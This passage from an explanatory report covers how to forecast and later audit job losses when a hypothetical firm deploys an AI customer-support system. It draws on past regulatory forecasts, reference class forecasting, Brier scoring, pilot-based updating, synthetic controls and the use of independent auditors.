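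**Incomplete compliance** with a rule corresponds to incomplete adoption of an AI system, because in both cases people do less than the forecaster assumed. OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens cost more per unit than the agency had forecast, yet firms spent far less in total, largely because many did not fully comply. Agencies also grant exemptions. The EPA expected its 1986 ban on the weedkiller dinoseb to cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year. It then let farmers in several southern states use another weedkiller, and they saved about $400,000 a year. The invented firm's managers might similarly exempt business customers from the AI system. If that cut adoption from 50% of the exposed work to 30%, the firm would lose 29 posts instead of 48.

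Unforeseen innovation can make a regulation cheaper than forecast. In 1986 no manufacturer could commercially produce HFC-134a, a substitute for one of the gases that damage the ozone layer. By the early 1990s most new US car air conditioners contained it, and replacing the old gases had cost less than analysts first predicted. Unforeseen improvements in AI would instead make job losses larger than forecast. If a new model raised the time saved on enquiries from 40% to 60%, the invented firm would lose 72 posts.

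Forecasters can also go wrong by assuming that a technology will be ready in time. The EPA expected fuel suppliers to meet a renewable-fuel target partly with ethanol made from grasses and farm waste, but producers made far less of it than planned. In 2013 the price of the credits that suppliers needed rose as much as 1,400% above the EPA's cost estimate, though speculation probably explains some of that. A firm takes the same risk if it bases its forecast on a feature the vendor has promised for next year.

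Firms have a reason to exaggerate the cost of a rule they oppose. Harrington and colleagues point out that honest firms may overestimate too, because they have little reason to work out the cheapest way to comply before the rule is final and may just quote the price of standard equipment. Similarly, a head of support may not have worked out which enquiries to hand over to an AI system when a forecaster asks before deployment.

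An agency's cost estimate is also more likely to be corrected if it is too low, because firms complain loudly about low estimates and nobody has as strong a reason to complain about high ones. At the invented firm, the vendor would object to a forecast that understated the time its product saves, but an overstatement might not be challenged unless the agents also saw the draft.

A forecast's errors can also cancel out. The EPA forecast that its programme for trading sulphur dioxide permits would cost $700 million to $1.5 billion a year in its first phase. Economists later estimated the cost in 1995 and 1996 at $700 million to $900 million, so the total was about right. But power companies traded fewer permits with each other than the EPA expected, which raised costs, and cheap low-sulphur coal had become easier to get, which lowered them.

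The invented firm could similarly lose exactly the 48 posts it predicted if managers handed over a quarter of the exposed work instead of the predicted half, and the system saved 80% of the time on that work instead of 40%. An auditor who checked only headcount would find no error. If managers later handed over 90% of the exposed work, the firm would predict 86 lost posts using its original 40% estimate, but would actually lose 173.

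### Forecasts of job losses from regulation

Few studies have compared an agency's forecast of job losses with the actual losses. In the 1970s and 1980s, according to Harrington and colleagues, the EPA made crude estimates of how many plants some rules would close and how many workers would lose their jobs. It later mostly replaced those estimates with broader measures of economic welfare.

Forecasts can disagree even on whether a rule will add or eliminate jobs. The EPA forecast a gain of 700 jobs from its rule on air pollution crossing state lines. A consultants' study published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, estimated that workers would lose the equivalent of 34,000 jobs a year. The consultants had converted lost income into jobs rather than counting people out of work, so payroll records could not have settled the dispute.

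The Cluster Rule, a 1998 regulation that required US paper mills to cut toxic releases into air and water, has one of the better-measured outcomes. *Do EPA Regulations Affect Labor Demand?* uses records of individual plants from 1992 to 2007. Employment fell by about 3% to 7% at some of the mills the rule covered, though only some of these falls were statistically significant. The rule could also have raised employment, since mills may need extra staff to run and monitor pollution equipment. Some estimates for the whole industry are much larger, but changing demand for paper and competition from foreign mills make the rule's own effect hard to isolate.

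At a mill with 400 workers, a fall of 3% to 7% would be 12 to 28 jobs, too few to distinguish from ordinary changes in its headcount.

The EPA's other forecasts for the same rule varied in accuracy. *Ex ante and ex post cost estimates of the Cluster Rule* (Morgan, Pasurka and Shadbegian, 2014) found that the agency had overestimated capital costs by 30% to 100%, partly because mills used cleaner technology and some closed or merged. Morgenstern reports that chloroform releases fell almost exactly as the EPA had predicted, while releases of some other chemicals fell by about half as much. Particulate pollution did not fall significantly.

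The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official economic forecaster, later revised its forecast of job losses from a higher minimum wage. When the government announced the new wage floor, the National Living Wage, in 2015, the OBR expected it to reduce total hours worked by 0.4%, with a loss of 60,000 jobs, as Recruiting Times reported in *Living wage could mean 60,000 job losses*. By the time of a follow-up, *The effects of the National Living Wage*, the OBR had kept its basic method but cut its forecast of earnings growth to 2020 by 2.1 percentage points, so the baseline had changed within months.

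The wage floor rose from £6.70 an hour to £8.72 by 2020, a 23% increase after inflation. An article from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, said that fears about jobs "appear overblown". In *The National Living Wage*, the OBR noted limited evidence that earlier increases had affected total employment. It lowered the fall in hours it assumed for a 10% rise in the wage floor from 4% to 3%. It kept this figure above what most research suggested because the higher floor would affect more employers who face ordinary market competition.

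The original forecast was probably too high, but total employment can't show that. Sixty thousand jobs are about 0.2% of the roughly 31 million in Britain at the time, too small a change to separate from everything else that happened over five years. The forecast was still useful because the OBR had published the assumption behind it, which could then be corrected using later evidence. If the invented firm publishes only "48 posts", nobody can later tell whether its assumption about adoption or about time saved needs correcting.

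### Why agencies rarely look back

Every US administration since Jimmy Carter's in the late 1970s has urged agencies to reassess existing rules, according to Fraas and colleagues. Comparing a rule's forecast costs and benefits with the actual ones is still not routine.

Agencies have often been able to do something easier than check their old forecasts. Morgenstern notes that their periodic reviews tend to focus on cutting paperwork and answering complaints about particular rules. During President Trump's first administration, agencies had to remove two rules for each new one, and they calculated the savings they expected, which produced more forecasts without checking the old ones.

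Harrington and colleagues observed in 1999 that agencies had neither a legal duty nor a bureaucratic incentive to check their forecasts. A review uses money and staff, and it might embarrass the agency that pays for it. Reviewers also struggle to get data, because firms treat their costs as confidential and federal agencies need approval before they can survey firms. The research group Resources for the Future tried to review whole classes of rules to avoid picking convenient cases. The data were too poor for that, so it invited researchers to propose their own cases.

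Researchers have mostly studied rules for which somebody had already collected the data for another purpose. Half of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed concern power plants, which must report their emissions, equipment and operations in detail. In other cases, researchers could use the market price of pollution permits to measure cost, or compare regulated and unregulated plants in the same public database. A review of a rule on salmonella in eggs compared illnesses from the strain found in eggs with illnesses from strains common in poultry meat, but could not show that the rule had any effect.

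Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 review used prices or tradable permits, although such rules are a tiny share of all regulation. Agencies overestimated the costs of seven of the eight. The costs of these rules are easy to overestimate because firms can choose the cheapest way to comply, so the sample probably exaggerates how often agencies overestimate costs in general.

Minimum wages get more regular scrutiny, probably because governments set them repeatedly. *Criteria for a higher NLW target* (2026), from the Low Pay Commission, which advises the British government on the minimum wage, uses evidence from past increases to model the effect of further ones. A firm that plans to introduce several AI systems can likewise use the errors in its first forecast to improve the second, whereas an agency that writes a rule only once cannot.

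Fraas and colleagues advise agencies to plan the review when they adopt the rule, naming the outcomes, the comparison group and the data they will need. They also suggest introducing a rule at different times in different places, so that the places that start later can show what would have happened without it. The invented firm's payroll will record how many agents it employs whether or not anyone plans an audit. But the firm won't be able to work out later how long agents took over each kind of enquiry before the system arrived unless it keeps those records from the start.

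## Writing the forecast as probabilities

A forecast of exactly 48 lost posts will almost certainly be wrong, and the agents who read it can't tell whether they should also prepare for a loss of 10 posts or 150. The invented firm's forecaster can tell them more by listing several possible outcomes with a probability for each. The forecaster can start from what happened at similar firms, adjust for this firm's own tasks and plans, and then widen the range to allow for the usual errors.

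### Starting from similar cases

Starting from similar cases is called reference class forecasting. The idea goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that planners usually take an "inside view". They think about the parts of their own plan and neglect how similar plans turned out, so they underestimate costs and delays. An "outside view" begins with the results of projects that other people have finished. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, point out that this theory rested on a limited set of laboratory experiments.

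Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large public projects, applied the idea to much more data and turned it into a procedure. A planner collects past projects of the same type, calculates how far each one exceeded its cost estimate, and adds enough to the new estimate to cover a chosen share of those overruns. For rail projects, planners had to add 40% to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% to cut the risk of an overrun to 10%. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005 (Flyvbjerg, 2006, *From Nobel Prize to project management*). Britain requires it for the cost estimates of new government-sponsored transport projects.

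Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method, and the comparisons mostly favour it. For 420 public buildings in Turkey, it gave the most accurate cost forecasts before the design stage, while statistical models did better once planners had detailed estimates. But a researcher who followed a Danish megaproject for years found no improvement in its estimates. Among 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method screened out some dams that would have lost money but also some that would have paid off, with no overall gain.

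Nearly all of this evidence is about construction costs, so it offers only loose support for using the method on jobs. Some critics attribute overruns more to complexity and honest error than to optimism. That matters less here, because a correction based on past errors can work whatever caused them, as long as the same causes still apply.

To correct a forecast of AI job losses this way, the forecaster would need a record of what many firms predicted and what then happened. Without one, the best substitute is what happened at firms that adopted AI. The studies described earlier give three rough figures for the 400 agents after one year:

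- Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots saw no measurable change in hours, which suggests no lost posts.
- Adopters of GitHub Copilot cut technical hiring by 29%. The invented firm hires 100 agents a year, so it would lose 29 posts.
- At Danish firms that adopted AI, employment in exposed occupations was about 25% below trend after nearly three years. That is roughly 8% a year, or 33 posts.

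The average is 21. A firm that wanted a low forecast could use only the chatbot study, so the forecaster should publish all three figures. Choosing the reference class is hard even for an honest forecaster. "All firms that bought AI" is a large but very mixed group, while few published cases would fit "support departments that bought a system to answer customers".

### A distribution for the 400 agents

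The formula gives 48 lost posts in its middle case, using the firm's own exposure score and estimates. The forecaster has reason not to rely entirely on the 21 from the studies, because the firms studied mostly bought tools that help a person, whereas the invented firm wants a system that answers customers by itself. Weighting the two figures equally gives a loss of about 34 posts. The equal weights are a judgement, but in a simulation study that Cantarelli and colleagues cite, combining a reference class with a model produced smaller errors than using either alone.

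The forecaster then asks what could make the result differ from 34 and chooses five possible outcomes. Each outcome is a change in headcount from the 400 agents in the pre-deployment budget to the payroll count in December 2027, assuming the firm deploys the system.

| Change in posts | Probability | What would produce it | Change after widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| −150 | 10% | Managers hand over 90% of the exposed work and the system saves 70% of the time | −185 |
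| −80 | 20% | They hand over about 80% and it saves 40% | −91 |
| −45 | 35% | They hand over about half and it saves 40% | −44 |
| −10 | 25% | They hand over a quarter and it saves 20% | +3 |
| +20 | 10% | They hand over half, it saves 40%, and enquiries rise by 20% | +43 |

The probability-weighted mean is −15 − 16 − 15.75 − 2.5 + 2 = −47.25, which is close to the formula's 48 partly by coincidence. The last four outcomes alone average −36, near the blended estimate, and the 10% chance of a very large loss in the first row lowers the mean to −47.25.

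Losses exceed 50 posts in two of the rows, so the chance of losing more than 50 is 30%. That figure is approximate because the −45 row stands for a range of outcomes, perhaps 28 to 62 lost posts. If the forecaster spreads that row's 35% evenly over the range, more than a third of it lies beyond 50, and the chance rises to over 40%. A forecaster who knows which threshold people care about should ask managers directly for the probability of exceeding it. Suppose the firm's managers also say 30%.

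The distribution implies different risks for current agents and applicants. Only the −150 outcome cuts more jobs than attrition can cover. In that case, the firm would hire nobody and lay off about 50 of the 300 agents who wanted to stay. An agent who plans to stay therefore has about a 1.7% risk of being laid off (a 10% chance of that outcome times a one-in-six chance of layoff if it happens). Applicants face much worse odds, because the firm would hire 58 people on average instead of 100.

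### Making the range wide enough

The surveys showed that managers' ranges are usually too narrow. The five outcomes have a standard deviation of about 46 posts, but managers' one-year forecasts for a group of 400 would typically miss by about 61 posts. The forecaster can correct for this by multiplying each outcome's distance from the mean by 61/46, or about 1.34. The −150 outcome is 103 posts below the mean, so it moves to 138 below, which is −185.

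In the last column of the table, the mean is still −47, but the department now has a 35% chance of not shrinking, up from 10%. The worst outcome would require about 85 layoffs instead of 50, which raises the layoff risk to 2.8% for an agent who plans to stay.

The firm's own past errors would be a better guide than the 61. The right width also depends on the firm's recent history. Altig and colleagues found that executives were less certain about the coming year if their firm had just grown or shrunk sharply.

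### Calibration and the Brier score

One case can't show whether a 30% forecast was right, because the department either loses more than 50 posts or it doesn't. A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many forecasts, about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen, about 70% of those given a 70% chance happen, and so on.

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of losing more than 50 posts is 30%. A firm that states 30% scores 0.49 if the loss happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so its expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A firm that states 5% scores about 0.90 if the loss happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't, so its expected score is about 0.27.

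The same holds for any true chance q, because the expected score equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which is 0.21 here. The second term is the penalty for stating a probability other than q, and it is zero only when p = q. A forecaster therefore expects the best score from stating the probability they believe.

A low score doesn't always show skill. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, the figure *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives for pure guessing. But if only one department in 20 loses more than 50 posts, someone who always says 5% scores about 0.05 without knowing anything about individual departments. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares forecasters with a constant forecast at the average rate. It also splits the score into reliability (calibration), resolution (how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones) and uncertainty,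 the q(1 − q) above.

Suppose a large employer deploys AI in 20 departments and six of them each lose more than 50 posts. A forecaster who gave every department a 30% chance of such a loss is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but gave no department more reason to prepare than another. A forecaster who gave 60% to ten departments, including those six, and 0% to the other ten is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better (lower) score of 0.12 and could have reassured staff in the departments given 0%.

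A forecaster with enough past forecasts can also use them to correct new probabilities. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on AI models. One standard method fits a curve from the probabilities a model stated in the past to how often the events happened. This method cut Claude Sonnet 4's average calibration error from 10.4 percentage points to 3.4, and its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. The correction did not make the model better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and its Brier score was still more than twice the human baseline of 0.061.

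### Why a firm might still understate

An honest forecast scores better only on average, and one firm may never make enough forecasts for the average to matter. If the true chance of an event is 30%, a firm that forecasts 5% has a 70% chance of scoring better on a single forecast than a firm that forecasts 30%. After ten independent forecasts, the first firm would still have about a 15% chance of being ahead, and after 20, about 11%.

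The score also doesn't account for the firm's other incentives. A firm that publishes a 30% chance of losing more than 50 posts may see its best agents leave before the launch, or face a union demand for severance terms. If it expects to save $200,000 by stating 5% instead, the expected improvement of 0.06 in its Brier score from stating 30% won't change its mind unless a poor score carries a penalty. Firms can also influence the result after making the forecast. One that stated 5% could keep 351 agents until the December count and make the remaining cuts in January, which is another reason to forecast for several dates.

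### Before purchase, after a pilot and before full deployment

A forecast made before purchase is the most useful to workers, who may still be able to influence whether the firm buys the system. It is also the least certain, because the forecaster has little to go on except the reference class and a rough exposure score. Altig and colleagues found that executives who were less certain later revised their forecasts by more, so an agent who reads a first forecast with a wide range can expect it to change. Someone thinking of quitting a steady job because of that forecast might do better to wait for the pilot.

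A pilot can measure how much time the system saves. Before the pilot, savings between 20% and 70% were plausible, which gave a loss of 24 to 84 posts if managers hand over half the exposed work. Suppose agents then check the system's drafts for 1,000 randomly chosen enquiries and 200 need fixing, the same one-in-five rate that saved 40% of the time in the earlier example. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true saving could be anywhere from about 36% to 44%, which gives a loss of roughly 43 to 53 posts.

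The pilot can't show how much work managers will hand over. With a 40% saving, the loss still ranges from 24 posts if they hand over a quarter of the exposed work to 86 if they hand over 90%.

The forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the original five outcomes. For each outcome, the forecaster estimates how likely the pilot would have been to show a saving of about 40% if that outcome were going to happen. These likelihoods are guesses, and they allow for some difference between the pilot and normal use.

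| Change in posts | Probability before the pilot | Chance of this pilot result | Probability after the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| −150 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| −80 | 20% | 60% | 27% |
| −45 | 35% | 60% | 47% |
| −10 | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| +20 | 10% | 60% | 13% |

For the −45 row, 35% × 60% is 21%. The five products add up to 45%, so the row's updated probability is 21/45, or 47%. The pilot hardly changed the mean, which is now −44, or the chance of losing more than 50 posts, which is now 29%. But it nearly ruled out the only outcome that would require layoffs, and it reduced the standard deviation from 46 posts to 36.

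A pilot can mislead if the vendor's engineers were fixing problems every day, or if it covered only email when most enquiries come by phone. It also can't show whether customers will contact the firm more often once answers arrive quickly. Nor can it show what the firm will do with the time saved, because nobody's job depends on a six-week trial.

By full deployment, managers will usually have set next year's budget and decided which enquiries the system will handle. A forecast made then should be the most accurate of the three, but the agents may have only weeks to act on it. The firm should keep the earlier forecasts and their dates so people can see when its expectations changed.

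### Forecasting tournaments and AI forecasters

The median forecast in the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, on the forecasting website Metaculus, is that total US employment will be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. Metaculus reports that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but warns that these questions look further ahead than its usual ones.

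The Metaculus questions cover the country and selected occupations, not firms, and they count job losses from any cause. To estimate AI's part, Metaculus compares its forecasts with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of about 3% job growth, which it treats as a scenario with little or no AI. But the Bureau now allows for some effects of AI, so the gap of about seven points by 2035 doesn't isolate AI's effect. Metaculus has also asked for forecasts that assume economic growth, or assume that AI stops improving, but hasn't yet published the comparison.

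*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Experts expected that if AI progressed rapidly, the share of Americans working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline. Their forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast it would improve. The invented firm has a similar problem after its pilot, when it knows fairly well what the system can do but not how managers will respond.

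AI systems have become good forecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) finds no statistically significant difference between several systems and superforecasters, although the human forecasts date from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin small enough to be due to chance. A union could therefore use an AI system to get a cheap second opinion on a firm's assessment, though the system wouldn't have the firm's call logs or budget.

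There is less evidence on how well AI forecasts jobs. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three language models predicted US job postings by sector. An average of the last three observations beat all three models on quarterly figures, though the two better models usually beat it on annual figures. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. But job postings for a whole sector are easier to predict than one firm's headcount.

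A workforce impact assessment also requires conditional forecasts of what will happen if the firm deploys the system, which are harder to make. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year ago, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts still rate them below the best humans. Even a correct conditional forecast may not measure the system's effect.

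Suppose the invented firm has a 40% chance of a sales slump that would cost 20 jobs with or without AI. It is 90% likely to deploy the system in a slump, to save money, but only 40% likely otherwise. The chance of a slump is then 60% if the firm deploys and 10% if it doesn't. Comparing the headcount forecast for each case would therefore attribute to the system about 10 job losses that the slump caused. The forecaster can avoid this by estimating headcount with and without the system at the same level of sales.

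## Auditing the forecast after deployment

Scoring the hypothetical firm's probabilities requires a count of the remaining agents and an estimate of how many there would have been without the system. Researchers have carried out this kind of check, called a predictive audit, on mines and power stations, and they often found that records were missing. The firm should therefore prepare for its audit before it deploys the system.

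US transit grants offer a working model for auditing forecasts. According to the Federal Transit Administration's *Overview of Before-and-After Studies* (2015), a city that builds a rail or bus line with a large federal grant has to archive its forecasts of the line's cost, service and ridership, and collect data on riders before the line opens. It collects the same data again two years after opening. Within three years of opening, it has to report how far the forecasts missed and why. The regulation, available on FindLaw, allows the grant to pay for the data collection.

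Transit ridership forecasts have improved somewhat since these audits began. The Federal Transit Administration's *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2021) covers 27 forecasts for lines that opened between 2007 and 2015. Thirteen were within 20% of the outcome, and the average line attracted 92% of the riders forecast. In a 1990 study of ten earlier lines, no forecast came within 20%, and the average line attracted 42%. Part of the gain comes from an easier test, since the older studies scored forecasts for 20 years ahead and the latest scored forecasts for the opening year. Individual lines in the 2021 study ranged from 33% of forecast riders in Houston to 159% in Norfolk, Virginia. When Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reviewed eight projects, only two had finished their studies, and both had about 30% fewer riders than forecast.

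### Lodging the forecast and keeping the records

The invented firm begins by giving someone outside the firm a dated copy of its forecast, with the unit, measure, baseline, date and data source filled in. It should also give them every later revision, because an auditor's verdict can depend on which version they score. Planners of a Portland streetcar line first forecast 8,100 weekday trips, then cut the figure to 3,900 before the grant agreement. The line carried 2,500, which is 31% of the early forecast and 64% of the late one. The transit agency also has cities record the reason for changing a prediction when they change it, because by the time of the audit people have forgotten or left.

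The firm then needs records from at least a year before the launch:

| Record | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Monthly payroll for each unit | The actual headcount, and who moved to another department |
| Hires, resignations, retirements and layoffs | How the firm reached that headcount |
| Contractors' invoices and staff numbers | Whether work went to people outside the firm |
| Enquiries by type, with the time each took | How demand changed, and how much time the system saved |
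| The AI system's logs | What share of enquiries the system handled, and how many an agent had to redo |
| Sales, prices and site closures | What else could have changed the headcount |

The counting method should stay the same throughout. If the old software counted a customer who writes three times as one enquiry and the new software counted three, the total would rise even if customers wrote no more often than before.

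### Estimating headcount without the system

Suppose a firm forecast that its baseline of 400 agents would fall to 352 by December 2027, but the audit that month finds 330, a loss of 70 posts.

The firm can make the system's effect easier to estimate by introducing it at different sites at different times. Suppose the firm has eight centres with 50 agents each, and draws lots so that four get the system in January and four in July. By the end of June, the early centres have gone from 200 agents to 188 and the late ones from 200 to 198. The early centres lost 10 more posts than the late ones, so the estimated effect is a loss of 10 posts in six months.

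The comparison assumes that the late centres show what would have happened at the early ones without the system. The assumption fails if head office, expecting the system in July, stops hiring at the late centres in spring. If the late centres had fallen to 190 posts, the estimate would be only 2 posts, even though the firm had cut jobs at all eight centres because of the system. The comparison also ends in July, when every centre has the system, so it can't measure the effect over the full year.

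The GitHub contract reviews that Raymond and Dillon used worked like a staggered rollout across firms. A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still waiting for one, and it made about 51 technical hires a quarter instead of 55. The gap is small because it averages in many firms whose decision the review didn't change. Scaling it up to the firms that adopted because of the review gives the 39 hires reported earlier. Raymond and Dillon also checked whether review dates coincided with budget season. Reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after the launch had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff.

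If every site gets the system at once, the auditor can compare the firm with similar firms that didn't adopt one. This works only if both would have followed the same trend without AI, and adopters often differ from non-adopters even before they adopt. Raymond and Dillon compared eventual Copilot adopters with non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release. Technical hiring at the adopters fell by 10.1% relative to the others, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. An auditor could have concluded from the first figure that AI destroys jobs, or from the second that it creates them. Both results probably come from the hiring boom of 2021. Adopters had hired more heavily, so their hiring had further to fall, but most of the people they had hired were still employed there.

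Simply comparing the size of firms' workforces is no better. Yu and colleagues found that the technology companies making the most advanced use of AI had much larger workforces than other technology companies, while headcount in other sectors had little relation to AI use. The difference among technology companies is more likely to exist because large ones built AI early than because AI made them large.

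A synthetic control is a weighted mix of other firms that together moved like the adopter before it deployed the system. Abadie (2021) illustrates the method with a study of how reunification affected incomes in West Germany. The average of 16 other rich countries was a poor match, with income per person about 14% lower than West Germany's in the 1980s. A mix of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands matched West Germany almost exactly, so its later income served as an estimate of what West Germany's would have been without reunification.

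For the invented firm, suppose the best match is a mix of 50% firm A, 30% firm B and 20% firm C. In the year after deployment, support headcount falls by 6% at A, stays level at B and falls by 10% at C. Headcount in the mix therefore falls by 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 5%. Without the system, the invented firm would have gone from 400 agents to 380. It has 330, so the system displaced 380 − 330 = 50 jobs.

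The calculation assumes that the system didn't affect the other three firms, but an adopter can take customers from its rivals. If C shrank only because it lost customers to the adopter, then without the system the mix would have fallen by 3%, to 388, and the true displacement would be 58. Abadie advises leaving out firms that the adopter may have affected, but its closest rivals are often the best matches. Firms that deploy similar systems must also be left out, and few may remain as AI spreads. With a short history or too many candidate firms, the mix may also match chance fluctuations instead of the factors that drive headcount.

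One safeguard is to calculate the weights from data before the launch and file them with the forecast, so that nobody can later choose comparison firms to get a preferred answer. The auditor can also test the result by treating each comparison firm in turn as if it had deployed the system. If several of them show a gap as large as the one between the deploying firm and the invented firm, that gap could easily be due to chance. With 19 comparison firms, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 20, so an auditor with fewer cannot reach the usual 5% standard of significance.

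### Scoring and explaining the miss

The firm forecast 352 agents and has 330, so its headcount forecast was 22 too high. Its forecast of 48 displaced jobs was close to the synthetic control estimate of 50. The auditor should score both forecasts. The firm also gave a 30% chance of losing more than 50 posts. It lost 70 in total, so that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49.

To explain the miss, the auditor replaces each of the forecast's assumptions with the recorded figure. Suppose the logs show that managers handed over 60% of the exposed work instead of 50%, which lowers the expected headcount from 352 to 342. Enquiries fell by 5%, which lowers it to 325. Five agents now spend all their time maintaining the system's answers, which brings it back up to 330. (The split depends slightly on the order in which the auditor makes the changes.)

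The auditor has to find out why enquiries fell. If sales were weak, the firm would have needed only 380 agents without the system, so the system displaced 50 jobs. If customers stopped writing because the system's answers were useless, the firm would have needed 400 agents without it, so the system displaced 70 jobs. Headcount is the same in both cases, but sales figures and complaints could help the auditor decide between them.

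The transit agency has used such explanations to change how cities forecast. Fourteen of the 27 ridership forecasts were off by more than 20%. Of those fourteen, seven relied on inaccurate demographic assumptions, five came from cities building their first line of this kind, and another five had problems in the forecasting model. The agency could hardly have found these patterns by auditing one line. It now requires a forecast for current conditions, which doesn't depend on guesses about future population, and gives cities forecasting software that it has checked against the results of earlier lines.

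### What one audit can show

A department's headcount varies for many reasons, so the auditor needs to know how many cases it would take to separate the effect of AI from ordinary variation. Suppose researchers compare two groups of similar firms, one that deployed a system and one that didn't. The number of firms they need in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

Here δ is the effect to be detected and σ is the standard deviation of headcount growth across firms. The 1.96 comes from using a 5% test, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no effect. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which means the test detects an effect of size δ four times in five.

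In the survey by Altig and colleagues, one-year employment growth had a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points. To detect a 12% effect, such as the invented firm's loss of 48 posts out of 400, researchers need 2 × 7.85 × (16.2/12)², or about 29 firms in each group. Some of the 16.2 points may be reporting error, because the figure compares headcounts from two surveys a year apart. When firms reported their past year's growth in a single survey, the standard deviation was 12.3 points, and at that level researchers would need 17 firms in each group.

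Detecting a small effect takes far more firms. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over three years. If employment growth is independent from year to year, its standard deviation over three years is 16.2 × √3, or about 28 percentage points, and researchers would need roughly 25,000 firms in each group to detect that cut. The survey covered fewer than 6,000 executives, so following up their firms could not confirm the average forecast. Researchers would do better to concentrate on firms that expect large cuts, because 220 firms in each group would be enough to detect a 7.5% cut over three years.

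Even a perfect comparison group can't remove the variation in a single firm's own employment. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the auditor would need it to reach about 45%, or 180 of the 400 posts. If the system displaced 12% of the jobs, the auditor would get a statistically significant result only about one time in nine. The estimate of 50 displaced jobs is a best guess with a very wide margin of error. The 16.2-point figure comes from whole firms, many of them small, so an audit of a large department with steady staffing could detect somewhat smaller effects.

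Even without a counterfactual, an audit of one firm can show how many agents the firm hired, lost and laid off, whether contractors took over the work, how much time the system saved on each enquiry, and whether managers followed their plans. The time saving is especially easy to measure, because the firm has thousands of enquiries but only one headcount. The auditor can then judge whether the forecast's assumptions were right, even if the system's effect on jobs remains unclear.

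It takes many audits to tell whether firms tend to understate their job losses. Managers' headcount forecasts miss by about 15 percentage points in a typical year. To detect an average bias of 5 points, researchers would need about 74 forecasts if the errors were independent. But a recession would push most firms' errors in the same direction, so forecasts from several years would be much more useful than 74 from a single year.

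### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Publishing a forecast can change the number of jobs lost. Agents who read in January that 48 posts will go may resign before the September launch. If the firm doesn't replace them, the department could be down to 352 by August, and an auditor who compared August with December would find no effect. In such cases, Abadie advises dating the start of the intervention from before people could have reacted to it, which here means January.

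Suppose the system alone would eliminate 30 posts, and that for every four posts the firm forecasts it will lose, one extra agent resigns and the firm leaves the post empty. If it publishes a forecast of 30, it will lose 37 or 38. If it publishes 40, ten extra agents leave and it loses 40. A forecaster who knew how people would react could choose a number that would still be accurate after they read it. In practice nobody knows the reaction in advance, and it can also reduce the losses. A union might use the forecast to negotiate a smaller cut, or persuade the firm to cancel the system.

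If the firm cancelled the system, the forecast of 48 lost posts would look wrong, as with the mines that never opened, even if the warning caused the cancellation. The firm can avoid this by making a conditional forecast of 48 lost posts if the system handles half of the exposed work by September, and none if the firm cancels it. The auditor then scores only the forecast whose condition came true. Three transit lines fell well short of their forecast ridership partly because the agencies had not made planned changes to bus routes. If the planners had also forecast ridership without those changes, the auditors could have scored that forecast instead.

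Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true, and a firm could exploit this by choosing a condition it expects to fail. Each added yes-or-no condition also doubles the number of forecasts, so three conditions require eight. The firm may also deploy the system because sales are falling, which causes the problem described earlier. Finally, agents who read "48 posts if we go ahead" may leave whether or not the firm goes ahead.

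### Who should do the audit

An experiment in India is a strong warning against letting a firm hire the auditor of its own forecast. Industrial plants in the state of Gujarat chose and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The economists then tested a different arrangement in a trial of 473 plants. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations, 240 plants carried on as before. The other 233 got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that independent agencies would re-check some of their reports. In the second year, these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. Their reports became more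 truthful, and the plants they audited cut their emissions.

Re-checking would work for an AI audit's payroll count but not for its estimate of displaced jobs, because nobody can measure how many people the firm would have employed without the system. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would therefore matter even more for that estimate.

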